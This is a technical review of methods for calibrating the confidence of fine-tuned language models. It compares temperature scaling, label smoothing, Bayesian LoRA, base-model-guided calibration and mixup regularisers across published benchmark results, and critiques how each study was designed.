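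Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reach their lowest points at different times in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimises neither. They instead apply temperature scaling after every epoch and keep the model with the lowest rescaled loss, along with its temperature. This gave a lower test loss across several architectures and kinds of data.

Rescaling does not improve a model's accuracy. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that temperature scaling on a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reduced ECE but did not change accuracy. The paper's own training method had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared and an average ECE of 5.0%.

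### Desai and Durrett's test under domain shift

Desai and Durrett tested whether a temperature chosen on one source of text also works on another. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, each with a second, shifted test set from a different source. For the first task, they trained on SNLI and used MNLI as the shifted test. For the second, they trained on Quora question pairs and used pairs of tweets, which count as paraphrases if they share a link. In the third, SWAG, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. Its shifted test, HellaSWAG, has the same format, but its designers made it harder for pre-trained models.

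The shifts differ greatly in severity. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% on Quora to 87.6% on Twitter, but it fell from 79.4% on SWAG to 34.5% on HellaSWAG, where guessing would give 25%.

Desai and Durrett fitted each temperature on held-out data from the original source and applied it to both test sets. They also trained versions with label smoothing (LS) at a strength of 0.1. The table gives ECEs averaged over five runs, and the LS figures are from before any rescaling.

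| Test set | BERT | BERT, scaled | BERT, LS | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | RoBERTa, LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.5% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Quora | 2.7% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| SWAG | 2.5% | 0.9% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Twitter (shifted) | 8.5% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.6% | 12.8% | 5.7% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 2.1% |

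On data from the original sources, scaling cut ECE by more than half in every case, while label smoothing made ECE much worse. Under distribution shift, scaling still helped on MNLI but hardly at all on HellaSWAG.

Desai and Durrett also computed the best temperature for each test source. For BERT it was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG. If one of four answers has a logit 4 above each of the others, its confidence is 0.95 at the first temperature and 0.50 at the second, so no single temperature can work well for both datasets. The best temperatures for SNLI and MNLI were close (1.20 and 1.41), which is why scaling carried over there.

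Dividing BERT's logits by 0.99 changes any confidence by less than half a percentage point, which can hardly explain the drop in ECE from 2.5% to 0.9% on SWAG. The five runs may have had different temperatures, some above 1 and some below.

Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally more effective under distribution shift. But it gave better calibration than temperature scaling on only three of the six shifted tests, and by a wide margin only on HellaSWAG. The smoothed models' confidence was far too low on SWAG, and similarly low confidence happened to suit HellaSWAG, where they were usually wrong. A developer who expected such a severe shift could get much the same effect by raising the temperature by hand.

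### Are regularised models harder to rescale?

Regularisation with soft labels during training may have some of the same effect as temperature scaling. For image models, *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) finds that it shrinks the last layer's input features, which is almost equivalent to dividing the logits by a temperature. Some advocates of rescaling argue that regularisation makes a model harder to correct afterwards.

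Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks on three image datasets and on the 20 newsgroups. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with three regularisers, including label smoothing, and measured ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Label smoothing | Label smoothing, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
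| House numbers | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 20 newsgroups | 20.8% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 5.2% |

Label smoothing was better on all four datasets before scaling, but on none of them afterwards. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports a similar reversal on CIFAR-10.

To explain this, Wang, Feng and Zhang recorded when the network learned each training example for good. After ordinary training, the size of an example's largest logit partly reflected how early the network had learned it, and so how easy it was. Label smoothing squeezed the logits of easy and hard examples into the same narrow range. Temperature scaling can stretch or shrink that range, but it cannot separate examples whose logits are the same.

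Desai and Durrett's language models are consistent with this account. After scaling, the smoothed models had ECEs of 8.2% to 11.4% on their original sources, compared with about 1% for the ordinary models. Scaling increased the smoothed models' ECEs in all six cases, which is possible because the fit minimises loss, not ECE.

The argument is weaker when applied to every regulariser. Wang, Feng and Zhang chose each regulariser's strength to minimise ECE before scaling, which puts the regularisers at a disadvantage after scaling. On the newsgroups, their only text dataset and the one with the fewest training examples, a penalty on the absolute size of the logits gave the lowest ECE after scaling, 2.7%. A mild version of focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies confidently, also beat ordinary training on the newsgroups after scaling. Fine-tuning datasets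 are often small too, so a light regulariser followed by scaling may suit them better than cross-entropy alone.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) describes a theoretical case in which rescaling alone is not enough. The classes overlap, and the network fits every training label, including those that are partly a matter of chance. The network is then almost certain of every prediction, so the fitted temperature has to push all its outputs towards random guessing. Training on mixtures of examples can give good calibration in the same setting.

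### When the new source has no labels

Defenders of regularisation reply, more practically, that fitting a temperature requires labelled data from the domain where people will use the model, which developers rarely have. Wang, Feng and Zhang left testing under domain shift to future work.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. They fitted one temperature on similar questions and another on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses.

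| Model | ECE, unscaled | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 17.8% | 2.2% (T = 2.18) | 25.1% (T = 0.53) |
| Vicuna | 5.8% | 2.9% (T = 1.42) | 9.5% (T = 0.85) |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2% | 5.9% (T = 1.98) | 6.1% (T = 1.48) |
| Mistral | 33.5% | 5.6% (T = 6.44) | 27.4% (T = 2.00) |

Rescaling confidence by a single number, fitted on similar questions, removed most of the calibration error in Llama and Mistral. When the number was fitted on Alpaca instead, it raised Llama's confidence when it should have lowered it, leaving the model worse calibrated than before. This is a severe test, because both the task format and the subject changed.

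Jin and colleagues propose a training method that raises the entropy of the outputs while keeping the task loss low. Training on Alpaca with this method gave a lower ECE than the Alpaca temperature on three of the four models, including Llama, where the ECE was 10.5%. However, the Llama result varied widely between runs, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Training also took about two hours per model, while fitting a temperature took less than a minute.

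Developers with labelled data from several sources can let the temperature vary with the input instead. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) fits one temperature per source, then trains a linear regression to predict the temperature from the model's internal features of each input. On microscope images of cells from experiments not used for fitting, a 50-layer network's average ECE was 26.2% without scaling, 13.8% with a single temperature, and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. The gain was much smaller on photographs of landmarks, where ECE fell from 10.8% with a single temperature to 9.8% with predicted ones. The method should work best when the new source resembles one of the old ones, and it needs even more labelled data than ordinary scaling. When labels are too expensive or unavailable, *SupportCal* (2026) fits the temperature using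 the original pre-trained model as a guide.

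## Keeping or borrowing the pre-trained model's confidence

A pre-trained language model's probabilities may be more reliable than those of the model fine-tuned from it. Pre-trained RoBERTa, for example, had an ECE below 8% when filling in masked words in seven kinds of text. Developers can fine-tune more gently, so that the model keeps more of what it learned in pre-training, or they can fine-tune as usual and use the pre-trained model to correct the fine-tuned model's confidence.

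### Staying close to the original weights

He and colleagues, who blame forgetting for high confidence on unfamiliar text, tested several existing ways to limit it. Two of them, adapters and LoRA, leave the original weights frozen. LoRA's addition to a weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen original matrix, and only $A$ and $B$ change. If $W_0$ is 768 × 768 and $A$ and $B$ have a width of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

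Two other methods update all the weights but pull them back towards their pre-trained values $w_0$. Pre-trained weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$ to the loss, which penalises distance from $w_0$ instead of from zero. Mixout resets a random share of the weights to their values in $w_0$ at each training step, and He and colleagues set that share to 90%. These methods were designed to train fewer parameters or to improve accuracy and stability, so any benefit for calibration is a side effect.

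### Practising the pre-training task

He and colleagues also proposed their own method, joint learning, in which the model keeps predicting masked words while it learns the labelled task. The loss for the two together is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln q_y(x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^0_i, p_i\bigr)\Bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|f(x)\|\bigr].$$

The paper prints this formula with inconsistent signs, so the version here follows its description. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, where $q_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class. In the second, $M$ is the set of masked positions, $p^0_i$ is the original model's distribution over the vocabulary at position $i$, and $p_i$ is the current model's. The last term limits the size of the text's internal representation $f(x)$, and He and colleagues compare its effect to that of temperature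 scaling.

The second term is a form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities. Suppose the original model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If the first word is correct, the ordinary masked-word loss is 0.02 for the fine-tuned model and 0.51 for the original. The KL divergence is 0.96, so distillation penalises the extra confidence even though the answer is correct.

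The masked text needs no labels. He and colleagues took it either from the task's own dataset or from Wikipedia articles used in pre-training. These are their ECEs for RoBERTa, averaged over five runs:

| Method | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | Quora | Twitter (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| Adapters | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 9.8% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
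| LoRA | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 8.6% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Pre-trained weight decay | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Mixout | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Joint learning, task text | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Joint learning, Wikipedia | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

(The Wikipedia version uses distillation. The task-text version predicts the original words, because distillation made little difference there on most tests.)

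The largest gain was on the Twitter pairs, where joint learning with Wikipedia text cut ECE from 10.1% to 1.3% (2.9% without distillation). Accuracy stayed about the same on Twitter and fell by less than a point on Quora. Training took up to twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

That result probably overstates the method's benefit. He and colleagues tuned joint learning on validation data from both the original and the shifted sources, and the best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3 on SNLI to 4 on Quora. A developer would have needed labelled tweets to tune it this way, and could have used them to fit a temperature instead.

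Freezing the original weights was less reliable. On SWAG, LoRA raised ECE from 1.4% to 5.1% and lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 80.0%. On HellaSWAG, it halved ECE with almost no change in accuracy. Desai and Durrett found the same pattern with label smoothing, and generally lower confidence could explain it here too. Adapters raised ECE on both datasets. Mixout improved calibration on all six tests but lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 89.8% on Quora and from 86.2% to 83.7% on Twitter.

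### Averaging over many adapters

LoRA protects calibration even less when a large model learns from a small dataset. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 68.0% and an ECE of 30.8% after ordinary LoRA training on a small version of WinoGrande. The model was therefore almost certain of nearly every answer, although its original weights had not changed.

Bayesian versions of LoRA start from the fact that many different adapters would fit a small dataset about equally well. (In this literature, "adapter" means the pair of matrices $A$ and $B$.) They estimate a probability distribution over adapters, draw $N$ samples from it, and average the predictions:

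$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p\bigl(y \mid x,\, W_0 + B_n A_n\bigr)$$

On an input like the training data, the samples mostly agree. On a less familiar one, four samples might assign the same answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, which average 0.71. These methods also centre the prior on an adapter of zero, which would leave the pre-trained model unchanged.

The methods differ in how they estimate the distribution. Laplace-LoRA trains one adapter normally, then fits a bell curve around it based on how sharply the loss rises in each direction. BLoB learns an average and a spread for every entry of $A$ during training. Training-Free Bayesianization adds random noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that keeps performance within a set tolerance. *Bayesian-LoRA* learns a distribution over much smaller matrices and generates $A$ and $B$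 from them. It adds only about 0.42 million parameters.

*Bayesian-LoRA* had its strongest result on the small WinoGrande set, where it cut ECE from 30.8% to 4.9% and raised accuracy to 70.9%. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of 12.8% on that set, BLoB 9.4% and Laplace-LoRA 7.8%. But on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than *Bayesian-LoRA* (4.6% against 9.2%), and Laplace-LoRA's average over all six benchmarks was slightly lower (4.8% against 5.0%).

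Label smoothing may account for some of the gain. *Bayesian-LoRA* uses it at a strength of 0.1 and describes the training settings as common to all methods. But ordinary LoRA's average loss on the small WinoGrande set was 2.75, which implies about 99.98% confidence in a typical wrong answer. Smoothed labels would probably have prevented such high confidence, so ordinary LoRA may have been trained without them.

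The paper also tested models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA under domain shift, using other science questions and four groups of subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions:

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Computing | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8% | 22.2% | 34.2% | 38.4% | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 22.7% | 17.4% |
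| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 12.8% | 23.9% | 17.6% |
| BLoB | 3.8% | 9.6% | 12.6% | 22.3% | 25.3% | 16.4% |
| *Bayesian-LoRA* | 5.7% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 20.4% | 16.5% | 12.9% |

On the four MMLU groups, *Bayesian-LoRA* had an average ECE of 15.2%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary LoRA. Temperature scaling, which uses a single temperature, achieved most of this improvement, with an average of 18.2%. The gap between the two methods was wider on mathematics problems, where *Bayesian-LoRA* reduced the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.2% to 5.8% and temperature scaling reduced it to 10.7%.

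An independent comparison is less favourable to Bayesian methods in general. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on Qwen3 models, though not *Bayesian-LoRA*. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization at every model size. They argue that the usual benchmarks are a poor test of fine-tuning because the models already know most of the answers. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

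With Qwen3-8B on WinoGrande, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than ordinary LoRA when the training set was small, but the methods became similarly calibrated as it grew. Samplawski and colleagues also added heavy noise to radiology images accompanying medical questions. Ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, whereas most Bayesian methods became much less certain. Temperature scaling again did about as well as the Bayesian methods. They conclude that a developer who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and fit a temperature. Sampling is also slow, since each sample needs its own pass through the network. *Bayesian-LoRA* with four samples took 2.8 times as long to answer as ordinary LoRA.

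### Borrowing a temperature from the base model

RoBERTa's masked-word probabilities don't directly give its confidence in a label, because fine-tuning adds a new classification layer. Pre-trained confidence is easier to use with generative models. On a multiple-choice question, the pre-trained model (usually called the base model) and the chat model made from it both assign probabilities to the same next tokens, such as A, B, C and D.

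Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's probabilities in place of labels. The simplest version of the idea is to run both models on unlabelled questions and choose the temperature $T$ that brings the chat model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's:

$$\min_{T>0}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{\text{base}}(x),\, \text{softmax}(z^{\text{chat}}(x)/T)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

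Fitting the chat model's temperature to match the base model's confidence makes the chat model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose a question has two options and the chat model prefers A by a logit margin of 4. If the base model also prefers A, with a confidence of 0.7, the best temperature for that question is 4.7. If the base model gives A a probability of only 0.4, no temperature can match it, because rescaling cannot push the chat model's preferred answer below 0.5. The best fit is then an infinite temperature, and a few such questions can make the temperature fitted across all questions too high.

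With $k$ options, the condition for the best temperature to be infinite is that the average of the chat model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their plain average. Luo and colleagues state that it is enough for the base model to give the chat model's answer a probability below $1/k$, but this is not always sufficient. For example, if the chat model's logits are 4, 3.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01, the best temperature is finite because both models strongly favour the same two options. Their experiments still support the general argument, since the temperature rose very high when they fitted it only to questions on which the models disagreed.

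Their method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only to questions on which the models agree. On these questions, the models are either both right or both wrong, so a confidence that suits the base model also suits the chat model. But a model calibrated over all questions may not be calibrated on this subset. Agreement between two models is some evidence that the answer is right, so the base model may be underconfident there. Developers will also apply this temperature to the remaining questions, which were not used to fit it.

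It nevertheless works about as well as using labels. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and averaged the ECEs:

| Chat model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

The temperatures fitted with labels came from small validation sets, which is probably why a method without labels could beat them. Part of the remaining 8% or 9% ECE may be measurement error, since each subject has its own small test set and binned ECE is biased upwards on small sets.

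The reference model does not have to be the one the chat model was fine-tuned from. OpenAI does not publish the base model behind GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used three small open ones. On medical exam questions, using Gemma-3-12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, and using Llama-3-8B, which was less well calibrated itself, reduced it to 8.0%. The method also takes little compute to run, since developers need the base model only to fit the temperature and can then discard it.

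### Scoring the chat model's answer

Many questions have no list of options, and DACA handles these only by asking both models whether a given answer is correct. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the base model score the text of the answer. The chat model writes a response, and the base model reads it after the question and assigns a probability to each of its tokens. The confidence is the average of these probabilities, so a three-token answer that gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.8.

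This version, BaseCal-ReEval, requires a second model of the same size in memory and a second pass over every response. Another version, BaseCal-Proj, needs less memory and computation because it replaces the base model with a linear map. Tan and colleagues run both models on the same questions and responses and record the last-layer vectors, $h^{\text{chat}}$ and $h^{\text{base}}$, that the models produce before predicting each token. They fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $Wh^{\text{chat}} + b$ is as close as possible to $h^{\text{base}}$. They then pass the mapped vectors through the base model's output layer to get approximate base-model probabilities. The chat model still writes its answers as usual.

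They tested chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families on four sets of open questions and on MMLU. These are the ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 17.3% | 45.3% | 38.3% | 52.6% | 10.7% |
| BaseCal-ReEval | 3.1% | 24.6% | 18.7% | 29.6% | 3.8% |
| BaseCal-Proj | 3.9% | 24.9% | 20.9% | 31.3% | 3.4% |
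| Temperature from labels | 2.3% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 3.1% |

Across all three models and five datasets, ReEval lowered the average ECE from 37.0% to 16.4%, and the linear map lowered it to 18.6%. For Llama on MMLU, both had a slightly lower ECE than DACA (4.7%). But on three of the four sets of open questions, an error of 19% to 30% remained, and a temperature fitted to labels did far better.

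The linear map transferred better to new questions than temperature scaling did. When Tan and colleagues fitted each method on one set of open questions and tested it on another, the ECE of temperature scaling rose by an average of 8.9 points, while that of the map barely changed. A temperature depends on how accurate the model is on the questions used to fit it, whereas the map depends only on the relation between the two models. However, the map requires access to the chat model's internal vectors, so it can't be used with models available only through an online service.

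The linear map works so well that it suggests post-training (the training that turns a base model into a chat model) distorts the information behind the base model's confidence without erasing it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence. It identifies a direction in a base model's internal vectors that tracks confidence, and shows that shifting the chat model's vectors along the same direction changes the chat model's stated confidence. This worked in all three model families tested.

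Developers can also combine the two models permanently. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges the weights of base and chat versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, with no further training. In its simplest form, the merged model is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}},$$

where $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the chat model. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses merging as a point of comparison, some intermediate value often gives higher accuracy than either parent and recovers much of the lost calibration. Unlike the other corrections for generative models, merging changes the answers as well as the confidence.

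### Presenting the answer as the user's

Another fix, which needs no base model, is to put the model's answer in the user's message when asking how likely it is to be correct. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message.

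The experiment tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered ECE by an average of 9.8 points when confidence was the probability of the word "true", by 17.9 points when the model stated a percentage, and by 26.1 points when it chose from a scale of phrases such as "somewhat high". Average ECE also fell on arithmetic problems and open-ended questions, and GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell by 8 to 11 points. The fix requires one extra query per answer.

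These figures probably overstate the benefit for an answer that the model chose itself. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong by design. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. When confidence is this much too high, anything that lowers it for all answers will reduce ECE. Their plots show no clear difference between the shifts for right and wrong answers, which suggests that the new wording mostly changes the overall level of confidence.

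### What the original model is calibrated for

Most of these remedies assume that the pre-trained model's confidence was worth keeping. For RoBERTa, the evidence comes from predicting masked words, and good calibration there does not reliably predict good calibration on a labelled task. Of the seven kinds of text that He and colleagues tested, RoBERTa's masked-word ECE was worst on the Twitter pairs, at 7.5%, yet joint learning with Wikipedia text brought the task ECE to only 1.3%. On HellaSWAG, the masked-word ECE was lower, at 3.2%, but the task ECE was higher, at 5.2%.

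Preserving the model's internal features isn't enough either. After joint learning on the task's own text, the model's representations separated Wikipedia passages from question pairs well, but the classifier still gave the passages high confidence. Joint learning on Wikipedia text lowered that confidence, even on passages from books that the model had not seen during fine-tuning. The method clearly helps, but it may work more by regularising the classifier on varied text than by passing on calibration the model already had.

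Base models that answer questions directly provide stronger evidence, though they are less accurate. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 6.6% and an accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 16.7% and 69.1% for the chat version in its usual format. If the base model's average confidence matched its 62.8% accuracy, it would be too low for the chat model, which is right 69.1% of the time.

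Calibration on the next token can also differ from calibration on the meaning of an answer. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so each wording has a lower probability than the answer they share. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure calibration on meaning by sampling many responses to a question and grouping them by meaning. If seven of ten responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and found that base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated by this measure.

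Their explanation starts from the pre-training loss. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer in those cases. Pre-training should produce this change if it is easy to learn. But to make it, the model has to predict how likely it is to arrive at each answer before it writes the first word. This is feasible for a short factual reply but much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation.

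Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, as the theory predicts. Chat models were not reliably calibrated with any style of response. BaseCal's average over tokens is cruder than grouping by meaning, because the predictable words in a stock phrase can raise the score of a wrong answer. This may explain some of the large errors that remained on open questions. Tan and colleagues did not test long answers or complex reasoning, where the base model is likely to be a much less reliable guide.

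## Which remedy lowers calibration error?

A fair comparison would fine-tune the same model on the same data with each remedy, put equal effort into tuning each one, report accuracy, and allow temperature scaling after each. Scaling matters because a regulariser can give lower calibration error than an uncorrected model but higher error than that same model after scaling. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) uses such a design, tuning six training-time methods under one protocol and then combining each with five corrections applied after training. Most comparisons of fine-tuned language models meet only some of these conditions, which is one reason they differ on which remedy works best.

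### Six tasks and eight alternatives

Kong and colleagues built six classification tasks from three datasets. They used all 20 newsgroup topics and the first 15, all 134 subject categories of a collection of scientific articles and the first 100, and all ten Yahoo topics and the first eight. They compared their pair of regularisers with eight alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning. Two of these are new here. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, repeats this ten times, and averages the predictions. Virtual adversarial training penalises the model if tiny, deliberately chosen shifts of the input change its output. These are the ECEs, averaged over five runs with different random seeds:

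| Method | News, 15 | News, 20 | Science, 100 | Science, 134 | Yahoo, 8 | Yahoo, 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.2% | 11.6% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 9.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.4% | 8.2% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.9% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Label smoothing | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
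| Entropy penalty | 7.2% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 9.1% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| Mixup | 6.0% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Manifold mixup | 5.0% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Both regularisers | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.5% |

Their method had the lowest ECE on five of the six tasks, and the entropy penalty had the lowest on the full Yahoo set. On three of those five tasks, their method beat the best alternative by less than half a point, but no single alternative came that close on every task. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning throughout.

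The tuning favoured the alternatives. Kong and colleagues chose the settings of label smoothing, the entropy penalty and both kinds of mixup to minimise ECE on held-out data from each dataset, but used one setting of their own method for all six datasets. Their significance tests add little evidence. The paper gives the significance level as 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05, and with five paired runs a one-sided test can reach 0.05 only if the same method does better in all five.

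They applied temperature scaling only to ordinary BERT, so the table doesn't show how the entropy penalty or their own method would have done with it. They consider a single temperature too inflexible, and on the 20 newsgroups it did leave an ECE of 8.2%. The data split could also explain this error. The sizes of their training and test sets match the standard split of this collection by date, in which the test messages are newer. If the held-out messages came from the older part, they were probably easier than the test messages, and a temperature fitted to them would leave the model overconfident on the newer ones.

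### What each regulariser adds

Kong and colleagues also trained BERT with each regulariser alone on the two newsgroup tasks. The radius is the largest distance any coordinate of the embeddings may move.

| Regulariser | Radius | Accuracy, 15 topics | ECE, 15 topics | Accuracy, 20 topics | ECE, 20 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4% | 9.2% | 84.6% | 11.6% |
| Off-manifold | 0.001 | 86.5% | 6.5% | 83.9% | 8.0% |
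| On-manifold | 0.0001 | 87.9% | 4.5% | 85.1% | 6.8% |
| On-manifold | 0.001 | 88.3% | 3.5% | 85.7% | 4.4% |
| On-manifold | 0.01 | 88.7% | 2.8% | 85.6% | 5.0% |
| Both | 0.0001 and 0.001 | 87.4% | 3.7% | 84.5% | 4.4% |

They conclude that the two regularisers complement each other, because removing either one makes performance worse. For calibration, whether adding the off-manifold regulariser helps depends on the on-manifold radius. With the default radius of 0.0001 or a smaller one, the on-manifold regulariser alone had a higher ECE than the combination on both tasks. With a radius of 0.001, its ECE was equal to or lower than the combination's on both tasks, and its accuracy was about a point higher. With a radius of 0.01 on 15 topics, its ECE was 2.77% and its accuracy 88.7%, compared with 3.69% and 87.4% for the combination. The off-manifold regulariser alone reduced ECE less and lowered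 accuracy by up to a point.

Choosing the best of several radii from test results makes the on-manifold regulariser look slightly better than it is. A larger radius probably wouldn't have helped the combination much, though, since Kong and colleagues report that its scores were stable for on-manifold radii from 0.00001 to 0.01. A developer who cares only about messages on the known topics could therefore drop the off-manifold part and save the extra computation. Any reason to keep it would have to come from its effect on inputs outside the known classes.

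For 15 topics, the best radius is larger for the on-manifold regulariser than for the off-manifold one, although their names suggest the opposite. Kong and colleagues reply that each regulariser's effect depends on its weight as well as its radius, so the on-manifold radius need not be smaller. At the default radius, the on-manifold regulariser's ECE on 15 topics was 4.48%, close to label smoothing's 4.35%, as expected from their near-equivalence.

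### Mixup before and after scaling

Park and Caragea came closer to equal terms, because they applied temperature scaling to every method. They followed Desai and Durrett's three tasks and training settings, with at most three epochs. "Guided" in the table is their version of mixup, which pairs easy examples with hard ones. The ECEs are for BERT, averaged over five runs:

| Test set | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Mixup | Mixup, scaled | Guided | Guided, scaled |
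|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.5% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Quora | 2.7% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| SWAG | 2.5% | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.1% | 3.6% | 19.5% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Twitter (shifted) | 8.5% | 7.2% | 11.7% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.6% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Without temperature scaling, guided mixup had the lowest ECE on all six tests. With scaling, its advantage on the three original sources almost disappeared, and on SNLI the remaining difference of 0.4 points was smaller than the variation between runs. With RoBERTa and scaling, ordinary fine-tuning had lower ECE than guided mixup on two of those three sources.

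After temperature scaling, the guided version still had a large advantage on Twitter and HellaSWAG, and even plain mixup did better than the ordinary model. But the ordinary model's results come from Desai and Durrett's paper, and Park and Caragea say only that they fitted temperatures on "development datasets". If these included data from the shifted sources, the mixup models' temperatures were fitted partly on the kind of data used to test them, unlike the ordinary models'.

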